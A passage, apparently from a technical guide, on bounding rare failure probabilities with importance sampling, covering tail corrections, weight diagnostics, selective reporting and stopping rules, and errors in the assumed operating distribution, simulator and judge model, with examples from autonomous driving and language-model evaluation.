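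The bound above 13.8 comes from replacing the 300 largest weighted failures with a fitted Pareto tail. This raises the estimate from 0.96 to about 1.0 per million, with a standard error of 0.08. Adding 1.96 standard errors gives 1.17. The bound is approximate and depends on the tail continuing as a power law beyond the largest draw. A guaranteed bound would need a limit on the weights, and the weights under this proposal have none. Clipping with an allowance would supply one, but the allowance requires exact tail probabilities under p, and in this one-dimensional example a tester who had those could calculate μ without simulation.

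All three diagnostics indicate that a few draws dominate the estimate. The ESS is only 3% of the number of draws, the largest weight is well above 1% of the sum of the weights, and k-hat exceeds its threshold of 0.7. The k-hat result is weak evidence by itself, because it is less than half a standard error above the threshold. Reporting the standard error keeps readers from treating a k-hat of 0.74 as a clear failure or 0.68 as a clear pass.

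The list of individual runs shows that the tester kept the highest one. Without that run, the normal 97.5% upper bound would fall from 1.06 to 0.98 per million, below the true value. The tail-corrected bound would change much less, from 1.17 to about 1.14, because it depends on the shape of the whole tail rather than mainly on the largest draw.

The stopping rule matters for a similar reason. A tester who accepted the first run with a reported standard error below 7% could accept only the runs that gave 0.80 and 0.83, the two lowest of the ten. Stopping rules that depend on the data are normal in adaptive methods. Gao and Karniadakis, for example, update their proposal until a test of the draws' spread indicates that they are close enough to the failure region, and then compute the estimate from those same draws. A tester can avoid this dependence by then fixing the proposal and computing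 the estimate from a new sample of a predetermined size.

The largest part of the overall bound does not depend on the weights. It comes from cases with severity below 13.8, which the proposal never draws but which make up 99.9999% of operation. The 300,000 ordinary runs covering these cases are 30 times as many as the weighted draws, but they still cannot rule out a rate of 12.3 failures per million.

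| Evidence about severities below 13.8 | Bound on failures there, per million | Overall bound, per million |
|---|---|---|
| None | 999,999 | 1 million (no information) |
| 10,000 ordinary runs without a failure | 369 | 370 |
| 300,000 ordinary runs without a failure | 12.3 | 13.5 |
| 3.7 million ordinary runs without a failure | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Proof that no failure occurs there | 0 | 1.17 |

A tester who has a good engineering reason to rule out failures below 13.8 can report the last row, but should state that reason beside the bound. Testers usually rely on such a reason without stating it.

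### Errors in the operating distribution, the simulator and the judge

All of these bounds describe sampling error. They assume that p matches real operation, that the simulator behaves like the real system, and that the tester recognises every failure. A larger sample does not reduce errors in these assumptions, so a report should discuss those errors separately.

In the running example, the assumption about p matters more than the choice of interval. If severity is exponential with rate 0.95 instead of 1, the failure probability is e^(−13.8 × 0.95), or 2.02 per million, twice the original value. Estimating the rate from 400 recorded disturbances gives a standard error of 5%, so an error this large is quite likely. To estimate the failure probability to within 10%, the tester needs to know the rate to within 0.7%, which requires about 21,000 records.

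The exponential shape is an even bigger assumption. On average, only one of 400 recorded disturbances exceeds a severity of 6, while failures begin at 13.8. The tester is therefore extrapolating the tail of p far beyond the data. No diagnostic based on the weights can detect an error in that extrapolation, because every weight is computed from p.

The tester can check other versions of p without running more simulations, by keeping the same draws and recomputing each weight with the new density in the numerator. With a rate of 0.95, the bound for failures above 13.8 rises to about 2.4 per million. Cases below 13.8 become at most 1.9 times as likely, so the bound for unseen failures rises to 23.3 per million. The overall bound rises from 13.5 to about 26 per million.

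For language models, small changes in p can have far larger effects. Angell and colleagues generated 25 harmless-looking rewrites of each query. For Phi-4, the query with an estimated failure probability of 5 × 10⁻¹² had a rewrite with an estimate of 1.5 × 10⁻³, 300 million times higher. If users were equally likely to choose any of the 26 wordings, the average probability of a harmful answer would be at least about 6 × 10⁻⁵, however precise the original estimate was. A failure probability for a single wording is therefore a poor guide to the failure rate in deployment, and a report should describe the distribution of queries as carefully as the number of draws.

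The simulator can introduce errors of similar importance. In their braking example, Dietrich and colleagues began with a set of starting conditions that is safe if the car can brake at 8 m/s². When they simulated a car that brakes at only 3 m/s², the failure probability within that set was 0.845%. A tester whose simulator assumed 8 m/s² would have found no failures in that set, however many runs they made.

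*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) describes a way to make a simulator more realistic by adjusting how often simulated human drivers make each kind of error until the frequencies of the crash types match real statistics. The method assumes that the crash rate from an error is proportional to how often drivers make that error. This assumption would fail, for example, for crashes that require errors by two drivers at once, because doubling the frequency of both errors would quadruple the crashes. Since the assumption holds only for small changes, the method repeats the adjustment in steps. Matching the crash types of human drivers also does not ensure that the simulator produces the situations in which an automated vehicle fails.

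Testing a learned system often also requires a judge, a second model that decides whether an output counts as a failure. Angell and colleagues note that such judges make mistakes. When failures are rare, even a very low error rate can distort the estimate. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in a million, the probability of a flagged response is about one in a million even if the model never fails. An estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹² can be correct only if the judge wrongly flags harmless responses less often than that. Missed failures lower the estimate, so a judge that misses half of the harmful responses halves it. A tester can measure how often the judge misses failures by having people review a sample of the failures and near-failures that the proposal produced.

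For the running example, which needs no judge, the separate statement could read:

The bounds assume that severity is exponential with rate 1. We estimated the rate from 400 recorded disturbances, with a standard error of 5%, and we have no records near the failure threshold. At a rate of 0.95, the overall bound would be about 26 per million instead of 13.5. We have not compared the simulator with the real system above a severity of 6. If real failures began at a severity of 13.3 instead of 13.8, the failure probability would be 65% higher.
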